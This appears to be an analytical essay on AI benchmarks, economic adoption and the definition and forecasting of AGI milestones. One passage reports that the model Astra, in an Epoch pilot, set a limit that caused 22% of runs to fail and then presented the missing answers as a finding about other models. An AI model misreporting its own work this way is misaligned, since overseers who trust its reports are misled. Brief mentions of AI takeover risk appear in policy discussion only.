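| Who marks the work | People, by comparison with a professional's | People, by comparison with a professional's | An AI, against a list of facts |
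| Best score, February 2026 | 4% | 74% | 30% |

Brand and Burnham expect progress on all three benchmarks to correlate with how useful AI is, but they argue that the tasks are too self-contained for a high score to show that AI could take over a profession. In each benchmark, the system receives one set of instructions, works alone and hands in one result. Nobody changes the request halfway through or answers questions about it. GDPval and the RLI also supply exactly the material that each task needs. APEX-Agents adds duplicate files and unrelated projects, which is probably more realistic, but it too leaves out the company's wider policies and strategy.

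In one GDPval task, an account manager at a medical equipment maker has to prepare a quote from a price list. In the actual job, the manager might also have to find out what the hospital needs, remember that it paid late last year and decide how much to discount. A system that writes excellent quotes saves the manager time but can't replace her. Brand and Burnham compare the likely effect of high scores to that of coding agents on programmers, who now spend less time writing code and more time planning, delegating and checking.

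The RLI is less vulnerable to this criticism because freelancers often work from a self-contained brief. However, it excludes projects that require talking to the client, such as tutoring and customer service, and work whose success takes time to judge, such as improving a website's position in search results. Even a perfect score would therefore leave much remote work untested.

Scores on APEX-Agents have risen quickly, from 30% to the 75.5% that Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* lists for Claude Sonnet 5.5. The two scores may not be directly comparable, because the newer one appears to come from a revised set of tasks.

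Astra, the model with the most striking intelligence score, has no comparable GDPval score. OpenAI's launch announcement did not include one, as EconoTimes (2026) points out. OpenAI defines AGI by economically valuable work, so a GDPval score would have been more relevant to its president's remarks about AGI than the puzzle score was. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra later beat its predecessor by 6.2 percentage points on GDPval v2, an internal OpenAI test. Without either model's score, readers can't tell whether that gain started from 30% or 90%.

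### Work inside a company

Epoch AI has also tested models on its own employees' work, such as planning research projects and designing graphics. The models had to gather context and use tools as an employee would, and Epoch graded their work by the standards it applies to its staff. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest average score, at 65%.

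Even with a score of 65%, someone would have had to reject or revise the work. In one pilot experiment, Astra set a limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then reported the missing answers as a finding about the models it was testing, so a manager who trusted the report would have been worse off than with no report.

Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that both models also fell short of Epoch's standard for employees. The earlier GPT-6 Astra had matched people on ARC-AGI-3 with one harness, but not on Epoch's tasks. This is the most direct evidence so far that a system can match people on an intelligence measure without being able to do an office job, although it comes from one small research organisation.

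Other tests show a similar gap between doing most of a task and finishing it. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* reports results on a set of long professional tasks. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scores 77.4% when partial work earns credit, but only 45.9% when it has to pass the whole task. Astra scores 73.1% and 42.6%.

A model's economic effect is hard to predict from its average score, because partly correct work may save no time. If correcting a flawed chart takes as long as drawing one, a model that gets charts 80% right saves no time. Once it usually gets them completely right, a firm can stop drawing them itself. For example, Hong and colleagues report that Fable 5.1 could usually make an acceptable basic chart in one try, so Epoch removed that task from the test and now partly automates it in its daily work. Progress from 65% to 100% could therefore have a much larger economic effect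 than the progress from 0% to 65% did.

One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* calls Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, defining AGI as matching most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer. This need not contradict Epoch's results because, as the essay notes, the definition excludes most jobs, where using a computer is only one task among many.

### Cost and checking

Mazeika and colleagues propose a measure called autoflation, the percentage by which the total cost of the RLI projects would fall if every client used the cheapest option that worked, whether a freelancer or an AI. This assumes that clients know in advance which projects the AI can do. A client who doesn't know also has to pay for the AI's failed attempts.

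If Fable 5 used its full $150 budget on all 240 projects, the total would be $36,000, or about $950 for each of its 38 successes. The average freelancer charged $633. The real cost would be lower because many attempts use less than the full budget, but somebody would also have to check all 240 pieces of work to find the 38 good ones. A client could do much better by using AI only for the kinds of project it usually completes, such as separating vocals from a recording.

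Computing is getting cheaper for a given level of performance. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Astra matched Fable 5.1 on the Artificial Analysis general index at $3.26 per task, compared with $7.63 for Fable 5.1. OpenAI claims that GPT-6.2 Astra beat Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam at about 5% of Fable 5.2's estimated cost per task. Human checking is not getting cheaper in the same way, so for many jobs it may soon cost more than the computing.

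### Adoption

In US Census surveys, the share of firms using AI rose from 18% in November 2025 to 22% in July 2026. At that pace, it would take almost five more years to reach half of all firms. But this measure counts a corner shop the same as a bank, and a firm where one person drafts emails with AI the same as one that has automated its accounts.

McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* reports that among companies with revenue above $1 billion, the share scaling up AI agents rose from 27% to 40% in a year. However, the share of firms reporting any effect on their operating profit stayed at 37%. The economist Nick Bloom, who advises Upwork, describes a similar result in a company press release (Upwork, 2026). Most of the nearly 6,000 executives he and his colleagues surveyed reported little measurable impact so far.

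Profit is an imperfect measure of economic effect. If every firm in an industry used AI to cut its costs by 10%, competition might force them all to cut prices by a similar amount. Customers would gain while profits stayed the same. Firms may also misjudge an effect spread across thousands of small tasks. Still, most executives would presumably have noticed if AI had already transformed their companies' work.

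Freelance work has changed more visibly. SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) describes a working paper by Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang of UCLA, who followed 49,610 Upwork freelancers from January 2021 to March 2026. After ChatGPT's release, demand fell about 7% for the kinds of work most exposed to language models. Freelancers' education, job history and ratings became less useful for predicting who got hired, while their hourly rates became more useful.

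In February 2026, near the end of that period, the best AI agent could complete only about 4% of the RLI's projects. This is a loose comparison, because the RLI leans towards visual work and the categories most exposed to language models probably involve more text. But it still suggests that AI can reduce demand for freelancers without finishing whole projects, for example by letting clients do more of the work themselves.

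AI also creates demand. Upwork reports that contracts for generative AI and creative production work grew 90% in a year, while earnings per contract fell 13%. Total earnings from that work therefore rose by about 65% (1.9 × 0.87 = 1.65). OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a study with Upwork, found that AI-related projects had larger budgets and involved more work. Both companies profit from this demand, and clients may be more likely to mention AI in bigger projects. But counting only the jobs that AI took over would miss this growth.

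### From code to software

Programming is the best place to follow the later steps because firms adopted AI early and much of the work leaves public records. He et al. (2026) found that pull requests, the bundles of changes programmers submit for review, were at 2.09 times their baseline. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180%, but software releases by only 30%. According to an MIT Sloan article on their research, downloads did not rise correspondingly.

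Each measure is closer than the last to what customers value. More code can mean more features, but it can also mean longer programs that do the same thing, or one change split into several pull requests. A release shows that a programmer considered the software ready, and a download shows that somebody wanted it. The effect shrinks at each stage, so a forecaster who treated growth in code as growth in useful software would greatly overestimate the gain.

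Part of the gap could close with time. Where code review is the new constraint, as Anthropic found, firms could hire more reviewers, automate some checks or let small changes through without review. But if programmers are mostly producing software that nobody needs, these changes won't increase the number of users.

### The case that AGI is not a milestone

Kapoor and Narayanan (2025) argue in *AGI is not a milestone* that no level of capability will bring sudden economic effects. They contrast AGI with the atomic bomb, which was a sensible goal for the Manhattan Project because its explosion was unmistakable and had immediate effects. They expect neither to be true of AGI.

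They give two main reasons. The first is that a technology affects the economy only as people adopt it, and adoption depends on other innovations. Somebody has to build useful products, workers have to learn to use them, firms have to change how they operate, and governments have to settle the rules. Electricity, computing and the internet took decades to spread. Even during the Industrial Revolution, annual growth averaged less than 3%, and it was remarkable because it lasted so long.

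The other reason is that usefulness depends on the setting as well as the system. Whether an AI outperforms medical researchers depends partly on whether society lets it run large experiments on people. Kapoor and Narayanan think society shouldn't and won't allow this, so no laboratory test could show that the AI outperforms medical researchers at their jobs. They conclude that people can recognise AGI only after its effects have spread.

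This is a strong argument against expecting economic change on the day a model reaches a certain score. The slow rise in the Census figures and the small rise in software releases both fit it. It is weaker on how long the change will take, because that part assumes AI will spread at the same speed as earlier technologies.

Kapoor and Narayanan also accept that they could be wrong about AI improving itself without limit, and that such self-improvement might cause some sudden effects even if wider adoption stayed slow. They want early warning systems for it, but say that definitions of AGI don't capture it.

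### Revenue, time and AI workers

The growth of AI companies' revenue is the most obvious evidence against slow diffusion. Reuters, citing a source, reported in August 2026 that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion. The Business Times put OpenAI's at more than $40 billion the same month; it had been $6 billion in 2024.

Together, these revenues are about 0.1% of the world's annual output. If they tripled every year, they would reach 1% in about two years, much faster than the decades Kapoor and Narayanan expect. Such growth could easily slow, though. Revenue measures what customers spend on AI, not what they gain from it. A firm that pays $1 million for AI might save $5 million or nothing, and some buyers are still experimenting. Continued spending by customers who have used the tools for several years would be better evidence of a gain.

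Another reply is that too little time has passed for effects to appear. The Census figures end in July 2026 and the UCLA study ends in March, but Astra launched in September. These data can therefore show only the effects of weaker models, many of which scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3. The timing is a good reason not to call Astra a false positive yet, but it isn't evidence that a large effect is coming.

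The most direct challenge to the diffusion argument is that a sufficiently capable AI would require less reorganisation than earlier technologies did. Factory owners had to redesign their factories to benefit fully from electricity, but an AI that could act as a remote worker could use a firm's existing email accounts and software and report to its existing managers. Firms regularly take on new employees without rebuilding their offices, so they might take on AI workers just as easily.

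Kapoor and Narayanan are extremely sceptical of such "drop-in replacements", and the tests so far support them about current models. The models failed every kind of task in Epoch's test, so they could not replace an employee who does that work. But those results don't show that better models would spread slowly. Epoch began to automate its basic charts soon after a model could make them. As an AI research organisation, Epoch is unusually willing to adopt AI, and a hospital would also have to consider patient privacy and liability for mistakes. An AI worker would remove some of the obstacles to adoption and leave others, so its effects would probably arrive faster than those of electricity, though at very different speeds in different industries.

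### No effect or a delayed effect

The weak economic results so far have at least three possible explanations. AI may save firms little even when they use it well. It may be valuable, but firms may need years to adopt it and reorganise. Or the models may still be too unreliable, as Epoch's results suggest, in which case the economic effects would follow quickly once the models improved.

Comparing output before and after adoption can't separate these explanations. Suppose a firm's staff save 4% of their time with AI but spend 5% of their time learning the tools and redesigning their work. Output falls by about 1% in the first year. If they then finish the learning and redesign, output rises to about 4% above its original level without any improvement in the AI. A researcher who looked only at the first year would conclude that AI makes the firm less productive.

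National statistics are not sensitive enough to detect small productivity gains from AI either. If the 22% of firms that use AI produced 22% of output and each became 2% more productive, total output would rise by about 0.4%, too little to distinguish from other changes in the economy. Data on individual firms over several years would be more informative, especially if they included which model each firm used and when the firm reorganised.

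| What researchers could measure | If AI has little value | If firms need time | If models are too unreliable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output of early adopters compared with similar firms | No lasting difference | The gap widens with years of use | The gap widens when better models arrive |
| Gains from a model that stays the same | Close to zero | They grow as firms reorganise | They stay small |
| Software releases and downloads after a surge in code | They never catch up | They catch up as firms change how they review and release code | They catch up when models make fewer errors |
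| Customers' spending after the first trials | It falls | It continues while gains build up | It depends on the next model |

The second row would provide the clearest test, because it separates improvements in AI from improvements in how firms use it. A company could keep some teams on an old model, give the others each new release, and compare the teams' finished work over two or three years. Few companies would want to keep staff on an outdated model that long, but some already upgrade late because of cost or security rules, and researchers could compare them with similar firms that upgrade right away.

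## Which milestone a timeline forecast should target

An AI timeline is a forecast of when some milestone will arrive, and people use it to plan. A government may want to know how long it has to write safety rules, and a university may want to know whether a new five-year course will still be useful when its first students graduate. High test scores, dangerous capabilities and economic change can arrive years apart, so even a perfect forecast of one may not help someone planning for another.

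### What makes a good target

A good forecasting target meets four conditions:

1. Somebody would act differently if they expected it in 2028 instead of 2038.
2. People who disagree about AI could still agree on whether it had happened.
3. It comes early enough before the effect to leave time to prepare.
4. A developer can't reach it just by training a system for the test.

Few targets matter to the people using the forecast, are easy to check, and arrive early enough to leave time to prepare. A rise in unemployment matters to a labour ministry and is easy to check, but once it appears, it is too late to prepare. A puzzle score is also easy to check and may come years before any effect on jobs, but the ministry would have little reason to act on it.

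Some forecasts can't be checked because they don't define their milestone. The last of the nine predictions in the *State of AI Report 2026*, by the investor Nathan Benaich, is simply "AGI 2027". Benaich grades his predictions every year, on every condition they contain. But as Lee (2026) points out in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, a Korean essay on the report, he gives no definition of AGI to grade this one by. Aguilera Briones makes the general point that a definition must be possible to fail before anything can pass it.

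### An exact date with a 21-year spread

Suppose forecasters knew that an AI system would reach a chosen intelligence score in 2028, but were unsure when AI would have a particular large effect on the economy. They consider three possibilities.

| Timing of the effect | Year | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| One year before the score | 2027 | 30% |
| Five years after the score | 2033 | 40% |
| Twenty years after the score | 2048 | 30% |

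The earliest and latest dates for the effect are 21 years apart, even though the date of the score is known exactly. If the score could also come a year earlier or later, the spread would be 23 years. A perfect forecast of the score would therefore remove only two years of uncertainty, while ruling out the twenty-year delay would remove fifteen.

Forecasters would still learn something when a system reached the score. If the effect hadn't appeared by then, they could rule out the earliest possibility, which would raise the chance of an effect in 2033 from 40% to 57%. But a government that needed three years to prepare and waited until a system reached the score would have a 30% chance of starting too late.

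Far more forecasters have predicted the date of AGI than the delay between AGI and its economic effects. By late October 2026, about 1,900 people on the forecasting platform Metaculus had predicted when the first general AI system would arrive. Only 35 had predicted how fast the world economy would be growing five years after AGI, and only 28 had predicted the share of Americans in work by then. The median growth forecast was 7.4% a year, with a range from 3.4%, which is close to ordinary world growth, to 11.6%, which exceeds the 10% that some people use to define AGI.

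### What each target would count as arrival

Metaculus has two questions about the arrival of AGI, and both rely on a battery of tests. An early version of the easier one, Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised, tested*, requires a single system that can do all of the following:

- pass a basic Turing test, in which judges try to tell a machine from a person by conversing with it
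- score at least 90% on sentences where common sense determines what a pronoun refers to
- do as well as a student at the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, a US college entrance exam
- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* and explore all 24 rooms in less than 100 hours of play.

Metaculus now calls this milestone "weakly general AI". To qualify, a system must have fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data. Training data drawn from much of the internet probably includes more than that, so a developer might have to build a special system to qualify, and the date of the milestone could depend on whether anyone chooses to do so.

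The harder question, about "general AI", has another four tests, which Manifold's prediction market *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested* also uses. The system has to pass a two-hour Turing test with judges who are trying to expose it as a machine, and assemble a detailed model car from written instructions. It also has to average at least 90% across a large set of exam subjects, with no subject below 75%, and solve 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt.

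In *Shrinking AGI timelines*, the careers charity 80,000 Hours considers this definition both too strict and too loose. An AI could do most remote jobs but not count because it couldn't build the car. Another could pass every test and still be unable to manage a long project or have an original scientific idea. Which error occurs depends on which abilities developers work on first.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI by occupations instead. A commercially available system has to outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. It may cost up to five times as much as the human labour it replaces. This definition is much closer to economic effects than a test battery, but it can still exclude AI that has large effects or include AI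 that has small ones. AI that took over every office job except one wouldn't be AGI. AI that could do every office job, but charged $400,000 a year for work that people do for $100,000, would count as AGI even though few firms would use it.

A footnote in the same publication describes the milestone as beating top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical tasks. An AI that was better than 95% of lawyers but worse than the best ones could meet the main definition and fail this one. The institute also asked its panellists when more than half of them would agree that AGI exists, so the forecasts are partly about how quickly experts will agree.

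The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, forecasts when an "automated coder" will arrive, meaning an AI so useful for programming that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. This matters because AI that can do all the programming could speed up AI research. But no company is likely to face that choice, so outsiders would have to guess what it would choose. A reader commenting on an AI Futures Project update suggests comparing a company's spending on AI with its payroll, because labour laws make layoffs a poor measure. OpenAI's chart of its researchers' daily AI use already comes close to this comparison.

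Ajeya Cotra, who edits the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, proposes the far more demanding target of a completely self-sufficient AI population, one that could keep making copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. The AI systems would need robots to maintain power stations, mine quartz, make chips and build data centres. Cotra is interested in whether AI could take over the world, and AI systems that killed everyone before becoming self-sufficient would also destroy themselves.

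Cotra warns against waiting for this milestone before introducing controls, because AI could take over while it still depended on people for physical work. The milestone would also be hard to date. She expects a period when AI and robots do most of the work and nobody is sure whether the few remaining people are replaceable.

Benjamin Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, has suggested an "economic Turing test". A machine passes the test for a job if an employer, after a trial of a month or more, decides to hire it without knowing it is a machine. Mann would consider AI transformative once it could pass the test for about half of all jobs, weighted by pay. A trial this long would test abilities that short benchmarks leave out, such as remembering last week's instructions, but testing that many jobs would take a great many trials.

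According to a news report cited by METR, Microsoft and OpenAI had a financial definition of AGI based on $100 billion in profit. Accountants could check this criterion, but profit depends on competition as well as on what AI can do. If several companies had equally good models and cut their prices to win customers, AI could transform the economy without any developer making that much profit.

The following ratings are rough judgements, and they compare these targets with the three intelligence measures.

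| Target | Matters to a decision | Checkable | Early warning | Hard to train for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal intelligence | Hardly | No, because nobody can compute it | Unknown | Yes, in theory |
| Human efficiency on ARC-AGI-3 | Hardly | Yes, if forecasters specify the harness | Late for cyberattacks, probably early for the economy | Partly |
| AGI Score of 100% | Somewhat | Partly, because scorers may disagree | Late for some dangers, possibly early for the economy | Mostly |
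| Weakly general AI (Metaculus) | Hardly | Mostly | Probably early for the economy | No |
| General AI (Metaculus) | Somewhat | Mostly | Uncertain | Partly |
| Occupational AGI | Yes, for labour policy | Partly, by a panel's vote | Late for some dangers, some warning for the economy | Yes |
| Automated coder | Yes, for AI policy and research | Mainly inside the company | Early for faster AI research | Mostly |
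| Self-sufficient AI population | Yes, for takeover risk | Not directly | Late for most other dangers | Yes |
| Economic Turing test | Yes, for labour policy | Yes, but slowly | Some, because adoption takes time | Mostly |
| $100 billion profit | Mainly to the companies | Yes | Little | Yes |

The targets based on real work are hard to game, because a developer who trained a system to do every office job would have created something economically important. But they are harder to check than a test score. The intelligence measures are the least relevant to decisions, since few people would change their plans because of a score unless they already believed it predicted something else.

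### Current forecasts and how much depends on the definition

In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, his colleague Brendan Halstead gave a 60% chance of one arriving by January 2030. The table compares these forecasts with others from 2026. Forecasts are medians unless the table gives a probability.

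| Target | Forecaster | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Weakly general AI | Metaculus, June | June 2028 |
| Weakly general AI | Metaculus, October | September 2027 |
| Automated coder | Kokotajlo, April | Mid-2028 |
| Automated coder | Halstead, August | 60% chance by January 2030 |
| Automated AI research | Todd, early 2026 | 25% chance before 2029 |
| General AI | Metaculus, June | February 2033 |
| General AI | Metaculus, October | November 2030 |
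| Self-sufficient AI population | Cotra, January | More likely than not within ten years |
| Occupational AGI | Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters, spring | 2047 |
| Occupational AGI | Forecasting Research Institute, experts, spring | 2050 |

The last two dates assume that AGI will arrive before 2100, which the median expert and the median superforecaster both consider 80% likely. (Superforecasters are people with unusually good records at predicting events.)

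The two Metaculus questions give the cleanest comparison of definitions because both medians come from the same platform on the same day. The median for the question with harder tests is a little over three years later. Wording can make a much larger difference. In the expert surveys, two similar-sounding descriptions of automation had medians almost seventy years apart.

Differences in definition probably explain only part of the nearly twenty-year gap between Metaculus's date for general AI and the experts' date for occupational AGI. 80,000 Hours suspects that Metaculus forecasts come from people who are unusually interested in AI. It also describes a 2022 survey in which superforecasters, using Metaculus's definition, gave only a 25% chance of AGI by 2048. That survey took place before ChatGPT, so some of the difference from today's forecasts reflects new evidence. Forecasts also move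 when the definition stays the same. From June to October, Metaculus's median date moved almost ten months earlier for weakly general AI and more than two years earlier for general AI.

Comparing individuals is harder because they may not be forecasting the same thing. FutureSearch tracks researchers' forecasts using one broad definition, that AI can do most purely cognitive work better, faster and more cheaply than people. But *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023–2026* notes that individual forecasters often use different definitions at different times. If someone's date moves from 2032 to 2029, they may expect faster progress or may just have started forecasting an easier milestone.

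The same problem appears when people judge an existing system. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* (2026) states that GPT-6 Astra meets the definition of AGI that Forrester had published 13 months earlier. Bauschard's *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?* (2026) calls the same model "proto-AGI", partly because it hasn't proved superior to people at most economically valuable work, as OpenAI's definition requires. A forecast of "AGI in 2026" would therefore be right by Forrester's definition but wrong by OpenAI's.

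Milestone names can also be misleading about their order. Metaculus forecasters expect the first superintelligent AI about 28 months after weakly general AI. Adding that to September 2027 gives January 2030, ten months before their median date for "general AI". This calculation is rough because it adds medians from questions that partly different groups answered. Still, forecasters could reasonably expect AI to surpass people at intellectual work before it can assemble a model car. By November, Croxton (2026) was reporting in *‘I was seriously wrong’* that, according to experts, superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as 2027, twenty years before the superforecasters' median date for AGI.

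### Forecasting the automated coder

The automated coder can be a useful target even if its exact threshold is unclear. The AI Futures Project estimates its date from three trends: the length of software tasks that AI can complete, the revenue of the leading AI company, and how much AI speeds up programmers. The project prefers the speedup trend because nobody knows what task length would correspond to an automated coder.

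Kokotajlo estimates that AI currently makes programmers at AI companies twice as fast, a gain of 1 times their normal speed. He thinks this gain doubles every five months. He puts an automated coder at 20 times normal speed, a gain of 19. Going from 1 to 19 takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so counting from August 2026 gives a date of about May 2028.

If the threshold were 32 times normal speed instead of 20, the forecast date would be less than four months later. The current speedup matters much more. If AI currently made programmers only 1.04 times as fast, which Kokotajlo considers close to a lower bound, the date would be almost two years later. Forecasters would therefore learn more from measuring the current speedup properly than from arguing about the definition.

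Forecasters who target an intelligence score can measure today's models exactly, but they don't know what score a model would need to have the effect they care about.

All three trends gave similar dates for the automated coder, which is mildly reassuring. But the project's members acknowledge that they might have unconsciously chosen estimates that confirmed their existing views. Their forecasts also assume that AI progresses as fast as is technically feasible, with no government intervention to slow it. Someone who expects such intervention should use a later date.

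### For and against forecasting an intelligence score

AI can reach a given intelligence score long before it has the economic effects associated with that score, so forecasting the score can help people who need time to prepare. If AI spreads as slowly as electricity did, a forecast of when models can match people would give governments years to change schools, taxes and unemployment insurance. A forecast of when output will double would not help them recognise the change early, because they might have to start preparing long before it appeared in the economic data.

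Scores are also less sensitive to events that have nothing to do with AI's abilities. A recession could keep world growth below 10% in a year when AI was making workers much more productive. A ban on AI diagnosis could stop hospitals from using an excellent system. An intelligence measure would still reflect the AI's abilities in both cases. But a government that limited the training of new models would delay high scores as well as their effects.

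The other advantage is that an ability battery can show which abilities are missing. If a model scores zero for long-term memory storage, a researcher knows what to work on, and a forecaster can ask when someone will solve that problem. By contrast, if a forecast of economic growth turns out too high, economists may not know whether the models were too weak or firms were too slow to adopt them. This advantage is a stronger reason to forecast the separate scores than to forecast the total.

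The main argument against targeting an intelligence score is that AI may become dangerous before it reaches that score. Suppose a regulator can require a safeguard that costs $1 billion a year and prevents an attack causing $50 billion of damage. If there is a 30% chance that the attack will come before AI reaches the chosen score, waiting for the score adds an expected loss of $15 billion. The regulator should be willing to pay for the safeguard several years before it is needed to avoid that risk. Aguilera Briones argues more generally that a definition meant to trigger protection should tolerate more false positives than one meant to settle whether AGI has arrived.

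Experts' own forecasts suggest that large effects could come before human-level breadth. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel how important AI would be by 2040, on a scale that compares technologies by their effect on society. Experts gave an average 35% chance that AI would be at least as important as agriculture, which is roughly the standard for transformative AI. Their median answers imply only about a 20% chance that occupational AGI, meaning AI that beats professionals in every office job, will arrive by 2039 (an 80% chance that it arrives this century, multiplied by a 25% chance that, if it does, it arrives by 2039). The comparison is rough because one figure is an average and the other comes from medians. But if the experts are right, a forecast that targets occupational AGI could give too late a date for the transformation.

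Models can also go from far below a threshold to above it within months. Between March and September 2026, the best models went from failing ARC Prize's newest test, ARC-AGI-3, almost completely to nearly beating it. A government that checked once a year would have seen almost no progress at one review and models close to beating the test at the next.

The institute's panel had a similar experience with METR's measure of the longest software task AI can complete 80% of the time. In a survey that ran from 20 April to 11 May, the median expert predicted that this length would reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, METR announced a result of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. AI can therefore improve quickly on work-related measures too. But METR's measure has no upper limit, so forecasters could keep using it to predict longer tasks, whereas a pass mark has little use once a model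 has passed it.

### Dropping or splitting the term AGI

Some researchers think forecasters should stop using the term AGI. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, argues in an essay that the term was helpful when all AI was narrow, because people could use it to refer to something far more general without agreeing on the details. Many also assumed that AI would improve evenly and so meet the various definitions at about the same time. Its abilities turned out to be so uneven that today's systems meet some definitions and fall far short of others.

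Toner distinguishes two uses of "AGI". Some people use it to say that the world will change once AI reaches a certain point, and she advises them to specify that point and explain why it would cause the change. Others use it only to say that AI still has a long way to go. She suggests they use "superintelligence" instead, which is also vague but still far enough from current systems to indicate a direction.

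Todd would also prefer more precise terms, and lists six kinds of AI that he considers most important. They are AI that can automate

- coding
- AI research
- most economically important remote work, at no more than the cost of a skilled person
- scientific research
- the production of its own inputs, such as chips and solar panels
- most economically important tasks of any kind, including physical ones.

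Todd gives a reason to expect a large effect from each item on his list. For example, AI that could produce its own chips and power might create a feedback loop of industrial growth, and AI that did most remote work could earn enough to pay for much more AI research. He also gives a test for automated AI research, which is whether progress would slow down more if a company stopped using the AI than if it fired all its human researchers. None of this requires deciding whether the system is generally intelligent.

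In a June 2026 framework, Aguilera Briones rates existing definitions of AGI on how well they could settle a public dispute about whether it has arrived, but doesn't propose a new definition. The criteria include whether a definition specifies which humans the AI has to beat and whether anyone can change the threshold after seeing the results. A separate audit records who wrote the definition, who profits from the verdict and who certifies it. The $100 billion criterion would raise a conflict-of-interest concern in that audit, because the companies that reportedly chose it also had money at stake.

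The framework's ratings don't automatically apply to forecasting. Aguilera Briones notes that forecasters need something that follows a measurable trend, even if it would make a poor public standard. For example, forecasters can use the speedup of programmers to calculate when an automated coder might arrive, but a court could hardly use a company's staff survey to decide whether a contract had ended.

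Kapoor and Narayanan are more sceptical in *AGI is not a milestone*. They sort definitions by whether they refer to AI's effects on the world, its internal workings or its behaviour in tests, and find all of them unsuitable as milestones. People can confirm the effects only after AI has spread, its internal workings are hard to observe, and developers can train for the tests. These are real problems, but a forecast can still be useful. A forecaster can predict when AI will achieve a given test result and separately estimate how long the effects will take to follow, as long as the forecast includes the uncertainty about both.

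If forecasters dropped the term "AGI", they would lose some of their record. Hundreds or thousands of people have forecast the same two Metaculus questions for years, so we can see how their views respond to new models. A new question would have no such history. The AI Futures Project compromises by forecasting several precise milestones but treating one of them, AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, as AGI so that it can compare its forecasts going back to 2021.

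Precise terms are also harder to communicate. Todd points out that almost all internet searches are for "AI" and "AGI", so a forecast of "top-human-expert-dominating AI" would probably reach fewer people. Splitting AGI into several milestones would also leave fewer forecasters on each question, and the questions about life after AGI already attract only a few dozen people each. Someone who forecasts six milestones might later claim to have meant whichever one arrived on time. Platforms could avoid much of this by keeping the old questions open with their criteria unchanged and adding a few new ones.

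### Different milestones for different decisions

Cotra argues that people should forecast different milestones for different purposes. This is the best approach, because what makes a milestone a good target depends on who is deciding and how much time they need.

To plan safety rules, a government could forecast when an AI model with its safeguards turned off will be able to take over a well-defended network while a human security team tries to stop it. AISI's Zero Energy range, which the Astra models have already beaten, had no such team. An independent body could run the test, and the result would be directly relevant to how companies should protect their models. The government should pay more attention to the early part of the forecast than to the median. If there is a 20% chance that a model will pass the test within a year, and a law takes eighteen months to write, the government needs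 to start work on the law now.

For labour policy, a ministry could choose a few large occupations, such as customer support and bookkeeping, and forecast when an AI will pass Mann's test in each for less than the usual wage. It would also need to forecast how quickly employers will adopt the AI. Suppose an AI can do a job by 2029 and employers take five years to replace half of the workers. A two-year retraining programme that started in 2029 would still help most of them, but one that started only after unemployment rose might not. With separate dates for each occupation, the ministry could also decide which workers to help first, which it couldn't do with a single date for AGI.

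The automated coder is a reasonable target for research planning. Suppose a laboratory is planning a project with two years of interviews and three years of programming. If it expects an automated coder in 2028, it should do the interviews first and put off hiring most of its programmers. If the forecast is wrong by a year in either direction, the laboratory would lose some time or money but no one would die, so the median date is good enough.

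An intelligence measure could also help with research planning. For example, a robotics company that can collect only fifty examples of each task needs to know when AI will learn efficiently from so little data. A forecast based on skill-acquisition efficiency might be more useful to that company than a forecast of economic growth.
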